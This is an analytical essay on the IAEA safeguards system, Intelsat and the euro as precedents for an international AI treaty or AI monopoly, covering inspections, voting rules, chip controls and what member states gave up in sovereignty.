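The IAEA has two jobs under its statute, which James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. It spreads the benefits of atomic energy, and it tries to keep its assistance out of military use. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons must also sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s, and they work roughly as follows:

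1. The government reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of every facility that holds any. Its own officials keep accounts of the material, much as a bank tracks money.
2. Inspectors visit to check the opening list and to see whether the buildings match the designs.
3. The IAEA and the government agree on the "strategic points" in each facility that inspectors may enter on routine visits.
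4. On those visits, inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample material, and check cameras and seals. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they can make some visits unannounced.
5. If the IAEA doubts that it has the full picture, it can ask for a special inspection, including at places the government never declared. The government has to agree, though the IAEA's board can declare the visit urgent and call on it to comply.
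6. If the board concludes that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions.

The government keeps some authority. It can turn down a particular inspector, and its officials can accompany those it accepts. If it refuses entry altogether, the IAEA, unlike Euratom, cannot seek a court order. The government may also take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a military submarine, though not to make a bomb.

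The system's main weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites for years while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre the inspectors knew well. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

A state with a protocol must report on fuel research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, as well as on nuclear material, and must give inspectors visas valid for at least a year (Nuclear Threat Initiative 2021). Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere, and a cotton swab can pick up traces of uranium that someone has tried to clean away. The state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect commercial secrets.

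No member has to accept a protocol. Diplomats at an NPT conference called this "the sovereign decision of any State" in a draft final document quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, but noted that a protocol is legally binding once in force. Nuclear-armed states have much more freedom. India and all five nuclear powers in the NPT have protocols that differ significantly from the standard one, and the American version lets the US exclude activities that matter to its national security.

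On 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The 191 include India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular sites, so it is a coincidence that the treaty also has 191 parties. Guinea and Somalia brought both kinds of agreement into force in 2026, according to an EU statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, bringing the number of protocols to at least 146.

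The protocol affects what the IAEA can conclude about a state. According to the EU statement, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states, declared or not, was in peaceful use, and it was still checking another 63 for undeclared material. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. In those states, inspectors can vouch only for the material the government has declared.

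### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, mostly in the 1980s. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ended the programme, and engineers took the bombs apart. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and de Klerk disclosed the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors then worked through years of production records to check whether the uranium was all accounted for, although the government had destroyed many of the weapon documents. South Africa kept its reactors and its enriched uranium under safeguards.

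Inspectors eventually accepted South Africa's account of its nuclear program, partly because the government let them go well beyond the standard agreement. Inspectors could not confirm in the same way that a state had deleted every copy of a model's weights, because copying a file uses up no material.

The South African case is weak evidence that states will give up a technology they still want. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose. The white minority government also expected to lose power, and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs.

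North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

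A 1994 deal with the US froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. It collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then demanded that it take back its withdrawal, which it has never done.

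North Korea could use its membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get help with nuclear technology, then withdraw and keep its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists. It has faced heavy sanctions because of its bombs, but it is still a member of the United Nations and governs itself without outside interference. In Krasner's terms, it kept its legal and Westphalian sovereignty but lost a good deal of control over its trade.

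### Iran in late 2026

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974, according to an IAEA report (2026). Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, but never ratified it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the US struck three of them on 22 June.

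Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The safeguards agreement has no clause that allows this. Before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. That is enough for ten bombs by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

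Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to inspect many facilities the attacks had not damaged (IAEA 2025). These visits ended when the US and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, in September, but not the bombed enrichment plants.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and either could veto any sanctions. Grossi told the Council in October that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister replied in November that inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's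 conditions were met. He said the IAEA's request was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry" (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran is still in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran told the IAEA it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allowed. But members of parliament have drafted bills to leave the NPT, and a senior lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament would pass one as soon as the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

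The IAEA has the same authority over Iran as it had in 2024, but almost no control. Iran has kept its authority over its own institutions, but IAEA membership did not stop two nuclear-armed states from bombing facilities that were under inspection. Western governments answer, correctly, that Iran had already broken the rules, as the IAEA's board found before the first bombing. Even so, other governments deciding whether to admit inspectors are likely to remember the bombing.

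The suspicion that inspections help an enemy choose targets would be stronger under MIRI's draft AI treaty. A member that moved its chips into monitored facilities would give the others a precise list of places to hit if they used the treaty's provision for strikes.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on one, for the third conference in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The US insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

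The text failed even after conference president Do Hung Viet of Vietnam had cut an early reference to Iran's breach of its obligations, any mention of North Korea's weapons, and a call for new American-Russian arms talks. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The last agreed document dates from 2010.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since such disputes also caused the failures in 2015 and 2022. Avoiding them might get a document adopted, but it would leave out the cases where governments most doubt that the treaty works. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use of nuclear technology were continuing six months after the conference.

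No member lost a legal right or gained a new duty because of the failure, and members pool no authority at these conferences because they decide by consensus. An AI treaty with the same rule would be as safe to join, but its members could not lower a compute threshold unless all of them agreed.

### What members got in return

The treaty does not promise its members protection, and many got it from alliances instead. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Germany has American nuclear bombs on its soil, but its chancellor cannot use them without the American president's permission. The American guarantee may well protect Germany better than a small arsenal of its own would, but Germany does not control it.

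In 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT and agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, and Russia, Britain and the US pledged in writing to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have deterred Russia, since Moscow held the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time to bypass them. In MacAskill's project, a founding country with one part of the encrypted weights would similarly hold something it could not use alone.

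Members got less technology than Article IV seems to offer. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, so help for developing countries depends on extra contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in saying this, but many poorer members share the grievance. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of the rest have benefited through medicine, farming and research.

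For many NPT members the main benefit was probably that their rivals also held back. Argentina and Brazil ran competing nuclear programmes until they agreed to inspect each other in 1991, and both joined the NPT later that decade. In Krasner's terms this mutual restraint is a contract, and it could break down. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. For now Saudi Arabia is moving towards more inspection. In 2024, according to the IAEA, it gave up an exemption for states with very little nuclear material.

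President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part, because many of the countries in such forecasts were never serious about building a bomb and others gave up because the US pressed them to.

How much control members kept over their own security has depended mostly on their allies and neighbours. Some also kept a fallback. Japan has a large civil nuclear industry and tonnes of plutonium from used reactor fuel, so it could probably build a bomb fairly quickly if it left the treaty. A state with plenty of chips that joined an AI monopoly would have a similar fallback only if the monopoly had not hired most of that state's researchers.

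### Bombs, reactors and frontier models

The NPT bars weapons but leaves civil nuclear power in national hands. A country that renounces the bomb can still build reactors, sell electricity and export fuel. An AI monopoly would cover the civil technology too, so a country that gave up frontier training would lose the most capable models for medicine, software and other civil uses, unless the monopoly supplied them.

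NPT inspectors can test a sample of a power station's fuel to check whether it is what the government declared. The uranium at Bushehr, for example, is enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade. Inspectors have no comparable test for a frontier model, since the same model can serve both civil and military uses.

Even in nuclear energy, civilian and military uses are hard to separate at the enrichment plant, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed international ownership to solve this problem. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed restricting enrichment to plants under multinational control. Governments instead supported a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Countries can draw on it if their supplier cuts them off, and they don't have to give up enrichment to do so.

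Frontier training is more like enrichment than like a bomb, so ElBaradei's proposal is a closer comparison for an AI monopoly than Article II. The proposal's failure suggests that governments that accept a ban on weapons may still refuse to give up a civil process with military uses, even with a guaranteed supply.

### Inspectors and chip controls for AI

Several AI proposals copy the inspection system without the monopoly, including the September 2026 call by 22 signatories for an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024) sets out one of the fuller designs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starting with national law. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run, and later might need its approval. Governments would also collect reports from large data centres and eventually inspect the centres.

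An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems and make them consistent. Like the IAEA, it would have to spread the technology's benefits as well as check for misuse. The counterpart to the NPT would be a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified the state's regulation. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that chips were where their owners said they were.

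Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing else about the chip's work, so this method would protect trade secrets better than the IAEA's visits do.

A member would give up less authority than it would to a licensing monopoly, because its own regulator would still decide on each training run. It would lose some Westphalian sovereignty to the auditors, and some more because the agency could reject its laws. This pressure would also reach countries with no frontier developer, since they need chips too. For those that now import chips freely, the agreement would be closer to coercion than to a contract, like the trade cut-off in MacAskill's plan.

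Belfield thinks the system could work because the supply of chips is so concentrated. Many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He admits that the case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on computing power, or if companies learned to spread training over many small sites. The system also needs the cooperation of the US, which now rejects global governance of AI.

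His fourth institution is a joint project between the US and its allies to train frontier models. In a late phase it would absorb the remaining projects, which would bring the plan close to an AI monopoly. Without the joint project, the plan would leave frontier AI under national control and subject to inspection, as the NPT does with nuclear power.

A state that left the Secure Chips Agreement would keep the chips it had already installed, as North Korea kept its reactor. But chips become outdated within a few years, while half of any stock of weapons plutonium remains after 24,000 years. Cutting off supplies might therefore work better against a state that left an AI treaty than it has against North Korea.

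## Intelsat: a shared monopoly on satellite communications

For more than a decade from 1965, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) ran almost all of the world's international communications satellites. Its member states owned it jointly as a business, and the United States led it. Intelsat is the closest working precedent for an AI monopoly, because Baruch's Authority was never created and Euratom's members kept running their own reactors.

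The US did not need partners for satellite technology, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958. But it was behind the Soviet Union in the wider space race, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win friends in poorer countries. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the US, was planning its own global network. Officials expected that network to serve mainly rich countries, because most traffic ran between the US and Europe and AT&T's satellites needed expensive ground stations.

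Congress therefore created a private company, Comsat, under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Telephone companies held half the shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. According to the company's anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978), its mandate was to build a global system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable".

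### The interim agreements of 1964

The US negotiated with European countries, which bargained as a bloc, and with Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to want one vote per state.

The governments agreed terms in August 1964, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The preamble refers to a wish for "a single global commercial communications satellite system", but none of the fifteen articles forbids a member to build another. Hadshar and MacAskill write that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems; if so, the ban rested on the preamble.

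Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. Comsat, which represented the US, began with about 61%. (Hadshar and MacAskill give 60.1%, but 61% fits the rest of their arithmetic better. Later members could take at most 17% of the votes, which would cut 61% to 50.6%, close to the 50.5% they report as the American minimum.)

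Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so Comsat could pass them alone if enough other members were present. On fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed Comsat's own by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the US also needed some European support. If members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points on some of these matters, and the votes of those three allies were enough to meet it. The US had insisted on including them as a counterweight to Europe.

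No decision could pass without Comsat's support. Comsat also managed the system, proposing the designs and running the contracts. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, though knowing who would win a vote probably made it easier for them to agree.

The European governments accepted these terms because the agreements were temporary. The US had to convene a conference on permanent arrangements, which both sides expected to be less favourable to the US because Europe's technology would improve in the meantime. The agreements set a target of January 1970 for the new treaty but stayed in force until it was ready. Negotiations began in 1969 and the treaty took effect in February 1973, so the US kept its stronger position three years longer than planned.

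### The voting limits of 1971

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), created an Assembly in which each state had one vote. It also kept a board of about twenty governors, who ran the satellites and whose votes were weighted by their countries' use of the system. No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. If Comsat's use entitled it to 50%, the board would divide the extra ten points equally among the other governors.

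| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1971 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of the votes | About 61%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after a delay | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors |
| Could the US block one alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |

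With 40% of the votes, Comsat could stop the other governors from reaching a two-thirds majority. But they could also pass a decision if no more than three governors failed to support it, regardless of how many votes those three had. Comsat therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

Members also pooled authority over the treaty itself. An amendment could take effect once two-thirds of the states, with two-thirds of the investment, had ratified it, and it then bound every member, even those that had rejected it. A state that objected could leave on three months' notice, and it had time to leave before it was bound because an amendment could not take effect until eight months after the Assembly approved it.

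### The duty to consult

France and other members wanted the right to build regional satellite systems, while the US wanted to keep a single global one. The result was Article XIV, which set different conditions for different kinds of satellite:

- For domestic telephone and television services, a member had to consult the board on whether its satellites would interfere with Intelsat's.
- For international public services, it had to consult the Assembly on interference and also on how to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat.
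- For specialised services, such as navigation or weather satellites, it had to supply information so that the Assembly could assess interference.
- For satellites that served only national security, it had no duty at all.

The duty covered companies as well as governments. If a private firm planned a separate international system, its government had to bring the plan to the Assembly, which had six months to respond.

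Members had to consult the Assembly, but the treaty describes its findings as "recommendations" and leaves "significant economic harm" undefined. Intelsat might still have argued that a member that ignored an adverse finding had broken its general duty to further the treaty's principles. The Assembly could expel a member for a breach, and an arbitration tribunal could hear disputes. But the argument is weak, since states that wanted the Assembly to have a veto could have written one into the treaty. Expulsion would also have been a mild punishment for a state about to run its own satellites.

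So the treaty did not give Intelsat a legal monopoly. Members kept the right to compete, but in the early 1970s they had no obvious way to get a satellite into the right orbit without American help. Under the AI proposals, a state would outlaw frontier training or ask permission for it.

### Symphonie and the American rockets

In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The German space agency's *SYMPHONIE A+B* still describes them as experimental. A CIA memorandum, *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), explains why the two countries wanted their own satellites. They hoped to catch up in aerospace technology and win more of Intelsat's contracts. Non-American firms had received nothing from the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% from the second and 6% from the third. France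 also wanted more political influence, particularly in French-speaking Africa, which the satellites would cover.

The governments at first called Symphonie an experiment, hoping this would qualify it for American technical help. Within months, according to the CIA, officials were saying unofficially that it was the first phase of a working system. By 1970 its cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

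Symphonie was meant to fly on a European rocket, Europa II, which failed on its only flight, in 1971, and which its sponsors later abandoned. The US was then the two governments' only realistic supplier, and it had already linked access to its rockets with Intelsat's rules. In 1965 President Johnson had approved a directive that told American agencies not to give other countries significant help in developing their own communications satellite systems. Any assistance required written assurances that the recipient would follow Intelsat's rules.

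American officials worried about setting a precedent. A government memorandum in the US National Archives discusses whether to launch a domestic satellite for Canada. It warns that if Europeans came to think the satellite was wholly independent of Intelsat, there would be "no way to deny them launch assistance for a European regional system".

In October 1972 President Nixon announced that the US would launch any separate international satellite system that Intelsat had recommended favourably. Without such a recommendation, it would launch only systems it had supported within Intelsat. Governments had refused to make the Assembly's recommendations binding, but the new policy made a favourable recommendation close to a licence for countries without their own rockets, and gave Washington a say in who got that licence.

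NASA launched the first Symphonie satellite in December 1974 on condition that France and Germany use it only for experiments and not sell commercial services. The two countries had themselves described the project as experimental. They still had the legal right to run a commercial system, but no satellite they could use for one. By Krasner's test, the agreement was a contract rather than coercion, because an American refusal would have left them no worse off than before they asked.

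Europeans learned the value of having their own rocket "the hard way", as Dubois writes in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*. Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, gives Symphonie some credit for the decision to build the Ariane rocket, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. European governments endorsed Ariane in July 1973, seventeen months before Symphonie flew, so the launch can't have persuaded them, though the American policies of 1965 and 1972 and the negotiations over Symphonie could have. Some governments, including Britain's, had long doubted that a European rocket was worth the money.

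Ariane first flew in 1979 and later won most of the commercial launch market, but Europe still pays for independent access to space. GRIP (2026), a Belgian research group, notes that Ariane continues to receive billions in public money although SpaceX has transformed the market, and that the states funding it do not all value that independence equally.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill's plan would write into a treaty the kind of pressure the US applied through its launch policy, and countries cut off from chips would have the same reason to build their own supply. Europe had a working rocket about six years after deciding to build one. A country cut off from chips might not have that long if AI were improving quickly, and chip factories depend on a much longer chain of foreign suppliers than rockets do.

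### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its founding treaty, the *Establishment Agreement*, calls it an open organisation, and members could use Soviet satellite channels free of charge until the end of 1973. Each member had one vote, which looks more equal than Intelsat's rules, but the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1972), leaves launches to members with suitable facilities, which in practice meant the Soviet Union. Intersputnik stayed small and did little to threaten Intelsat.

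Intelsat's own members did more damage. They began to use domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, including systems for Europe and the Arab countries. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate American systems for international traffic were in the national interest. He barred them from connecting to the public telephone network, Intelsat's main source of revenue, and required them to go through the Article XIV consultation. The other members could have advised against the American systems but could not have stopped them.

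The US had wanted a single system while it dominated Intelsat, but it now used the freedom France had fought for and allowed separate systems. PanAmSat, the first of the new American companies, launched its first satellite in 1988 on an Ariane rocket.

Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic in the 1990s. Hadshar and MacAskill explain that competition also weakened the bargain between rich and poor members. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and with the Cold War over, the US had less reason to use satellites to win friends. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did in 2001.

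A small intergovernmental body remains. Its member states used to vote on how to run the satellite system. Under the amended treaty (Omnilex, *Accord relatif à l'Organisation internationale de télécommunications par satellites*), they now check that the company that owns the system offers access without discrimination and keeps serving countries that depend on its satellites.

### What members gave up

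| Kind of sovereignty | What membership changed | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International legal | Amendments could bind a state that had rejected them, but it could leave first | Very little |
| Westphalian | Intelsat enjoyed tax exemptions and legal immunities, and tribunals could decide disputes | Very little |
| Domestic | Governments still chose and regulated their own telephone companies | None |
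| Interdependence | A weighted vote set the price and supply of satellite links, and rival systems required consultation | Some control of one market |

Intelsat also had to approve any ground station that used its satellites, including those on a member's own territory. This approval governed only the connection to Intelsat's satellites, so a government could build any station it liked and use it with someone else's satellite.

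Many members gained control over their communications. A country could own its ground station and decide who used it, and it no longer had to route its calls through the cable and radio networks of a former colonial power. European governments had wanted to protect those networks, so some of what they lost went to developing countries.

Members could leave Intelsat in practice. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice in September 1976, and its withdrawal took effect three months later. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977. Intelsat did not affect members' international legal sovereignty, but its membership still reflected disputes over which governments other states recognised.

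### Intelsat as a model for AGI

People who design international AGI projects usually look to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Hadshar and MacAskill offer Intelsat as a complement to these models because they expect the main uses of AGI to be commercial, though they don't claim it is clearly better. They say it shows that several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. The founding governments agreed on terms within two years of the 1962 Act, and the satellites reached every inhabited part of the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

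Hadshar and MacAskill also argue that sharing served the US better than acting alone. The US chose a multilateral system before any ally had pressed for one, because imposing its own would have won it fewer friends. Its allies got technical knowledge and some votes. Setting up the project also let the US steer the technology. Intelsat adopted satellites that stay above one point on the Equator instead of the lower-orbit ones that AT&T preferred. Hadshar and MacAskill hope an AI project could similarly favour safer systems.

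They call Intelsat a promising model for a joint AGI project if there is to be one, without claiming that such a project is desirable. They also list differences between the two, such as AGI's greater military importance and the larger role of private companies. They think the US would depend more on its allies than it did with Intelsat, because a Dutch company makes the machines needed for the best chips and a Taiwanese company makes the chips.

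The military difference is more serious than they acknowledge. They suggest a small membership, perhaps limited to countries that already share intelligence. That would make secrets easier to keep, but Intelsat was easy to join because its satellites did one narrow job, relaying telephone calls, and its treaty exempted national security systems altogether, so no member had to share anything its armed forces relied on. An AGI project could not offer that exemption or one like Euratom's.

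Leaving an AI monopoly would also be harder than leaving Intelsat. A country that left Intelsat could still use undersea cables, and by the 1980s it could rent capacity on other satellites. It could also build its own satellites, since it had never promised not to. A country that left an AI monopoly might have no alternative, because the monopoly's purpose would be to prevent one.

Hadshar and MacAskill recommend interim agreements most for speed, but these may be the riskiest part of the model to copy. In 1964 the Europeans could accept a weak position because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. AGI could increase the leader's advantage, since a country with the best AI could use it to build the next generation. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the US might then be less willing to trade away its later influence. The other members would have little leverage at the renegotiation.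 If the interim rules stayed in force until a new treaty was ready, as they did in 1964, the US could wait, and a delay of three years, which mattered little for satellites, could be decisive for AI.

In Krasner's account, a bargain lasts only if nobody able to upset it has a better alternative, and by the time of its 1984 decision the US had one. The decision broke no rule, and the other members could absorb the change because competition mostly brought them cheaper calls. If the US left an AGI project after the project succeeded, its partners would already have closed their own programmes and might face a country with far more capable AI than theirs. Their votes in the project would no longer help them, so they would need some physical control over the models or the chips.

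## The euro: giving up control of the currency

The 21 states that now use the euro have handed over their monetary policy, the power to set interest rates and create money, and have no agreed way to take it back. Intelsat's members, by contrast, shared one business and could leave it within months.

### What members handed over

The EU treaty (European Union, 2012) gives the Union "exclusive competence" over monetary policy for states that use the euro, so these states can legislate on it only if the Union lets them. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets the policy, and the national central banks help carry it out.

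| Instrument | Who holds it now |
| --- | --- |
| Interest rates | The ECB |
| Banknotes | The ECB authorises them, and national central banks also issue them |
| Coins | Governments, up to a volume the ECB approves |
| Exchange rate | Markets set one rate for the euro, and EU ministers can make agreements about it |
| Official foreign reserves | The ECB and the national central banks together |
| Taxes and spending | Governments, within EU limits on deficits |

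Commercial banks borrow from the central bank, and the interest rate it charges them influences every other interest rate in the economy. In a panic, when depositors all want their money back at once, the central bank is the only lender that can't run out of cash. A country that adopts the euro shares both powers with the other members.

Members both pooled and delegated this authority. The governors of the national central banks vote together on policy, and the result binds every country. But Article 130 of the treaty forbids them to take instructions from their governments, so a finance minister who dislikes an interest rate can't order the governor to vote against it.

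### How votes work at the ECB

The Governing Council decides monetary policy. It consists of the six Executive Board members, whom the heads of government appoint, and the 21 national governors. The board members always vote, while the governors share 15 votes, which rotate among them every month.

According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated when Bulgaria joined the euro), the governors of the five largest economies (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, and the other sixteen share eleven. Germany's governor therefore votes in 80% of months, and Malta's in about 69%. All governors may attend and speak even when they cannot vote.

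The council can decide by simple majority but usually reaches a consensus. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) describes an exception for questions about the bank's capital, reserves and profits. On those, each country's vote depends on how much capital it has paid in, and the board members have no vote. The ECB weights votes by money on financial matters, as Intelsat's board did, but gives money much less weight on monetary policy.

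Germany, which had the strongest currency, gave up the most. It went from setting its own policy to having one vote among 21, and the other members have outvoted it. In September 2012 the ECB's council approved a plan to buy the bonds of struggling governments, although Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, publicly opposed it. Germany had already obtained much of what it wanted when the ECB was designed. The ECB's main goal is stable prices and politicians can't give it orders, which was also true of Germany's central bank before it.

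### Following the Bundesbank without a vote

Many of the other members could argue that they had little to lose. In 1979 most countries in the European Community agreed to keep their exchange rates within narrow limits of one another. Germany had low inflation and the most trusted currency, so in practice the others tied their currencies to the mark.

If the Dutch central bank set its interest rate well below the German one, investors would sell guilders and buy marks, and the guilder would fall towards the lowest value its peg to the mark allowed. The bank could use its reserves to buy guilders, but these would eventually run out, so it would have to raise its rate. Wim Duisenberg, who headed the Dutch central bank and later became the ECB's first president, was nicknamed "Mr Fifteen Minutes" for how quickly he followed rate changes by Germany's Bundesbank.

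Before the euro, the Netherlands had full legal authority over its interest rates but almost no control over them, because they followed those of the Bundesbank, which had a duty to keep prices stable in Germany and gave Dutch officials no vote. Draghi (2019) argued in *Sovereignty in a globalised world*, a speech he gave as president of the ECB, that governments regained monetary sovereignty together by creating the euro, after more than a decade of bad experiences. He saw sovereignty as the ability to control outcomes, which a country can lack even if it makes its own laws.

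Draghi's conclusion depends largely on defining sovereignty as control. A country that exchanges a power it can't use for a vote gains sovereignty in that sense, but it loses a good deal if sovereignty means constitutional authority, as it does for Philpott. Draghi was also defending the institution he led, but his description of the old system is hard to dispute, and the crisis of 1992 illustrates it.

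### The crisis of 1992

After reunification in 1990, Germany's government spent heavily in the east and prices rose. The Bundesbank raised interest rates to bring inflation down. Britain was in recession and needed lower rates, but it had tied the pound to the mark in October 1990, so it had to keep its rates high. Investors doubted it would keep them high for long, and sold pounds.

On 16 September 1992 the Bank of England spent billions of pounds of its reserves buying sterling. The government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12% and said it would go to 15% the next day. Traders kept selling sterling, and that evening Britain suspended its membership of the exchange-rate mechanism. Italy left too. Sweden, which had pegged the krona without joining the mechanism, briefly raised its overnight lending rate to 500%, but let the krona float in November.

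The crisis supports Draghi's argument. Nobody disputed the British government's right to set interest rates, but for most of that day it chose rates that it did not want and could not make effective.

But a government that pegs its currency can take back control of it, though not without losses. Britain dropped its peg in one evening in 1992, without asking another government's permission. By January 1993 it had cut its main interest rate to 6%. The pound fell, which made British exports cheaper, and the economy recovered while inflation stayed fairly low. The losses included reserves and the Conservative government's reputation for managing the economy.

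Joining the euro therefore gives a country a vote on monetary policy but is hard to reverse, while keeping a currency peg preserves an independence that is hard to use. A country that would never have dropped its peg, as was probably true of the Netherlands, gains from the vote and loses little. A country whose economy often moves differently from Germany's may benefit more from keeping the option to drop its peg.

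### Greece in 2015

Greece used the euro, so it had no peg to drop. Its government had borrowed far too much, and since 2010 it had depended on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund. The loans came with conditions on its budget and laws. In January 2015 voters elected a government that had promised to end the austerity those conditions required.

Greek banks held many Greek government bonds, which they used as collateral for loans. The bonds' credit ratings were too low for the ECB's normal rules, which it had waived for Greece until February. New Bagehot's *Greece*, a case study from a Yale University project on financial crises, explains that the banks then turned again to emergency lending from the Bank of Greece, at a higher interest rate. Greece lost control at this step because its banks now relied on a credit line that the ECB's council reviewed every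 two weeks. It lost no authority, since the ECB had always set its own collateral rules.

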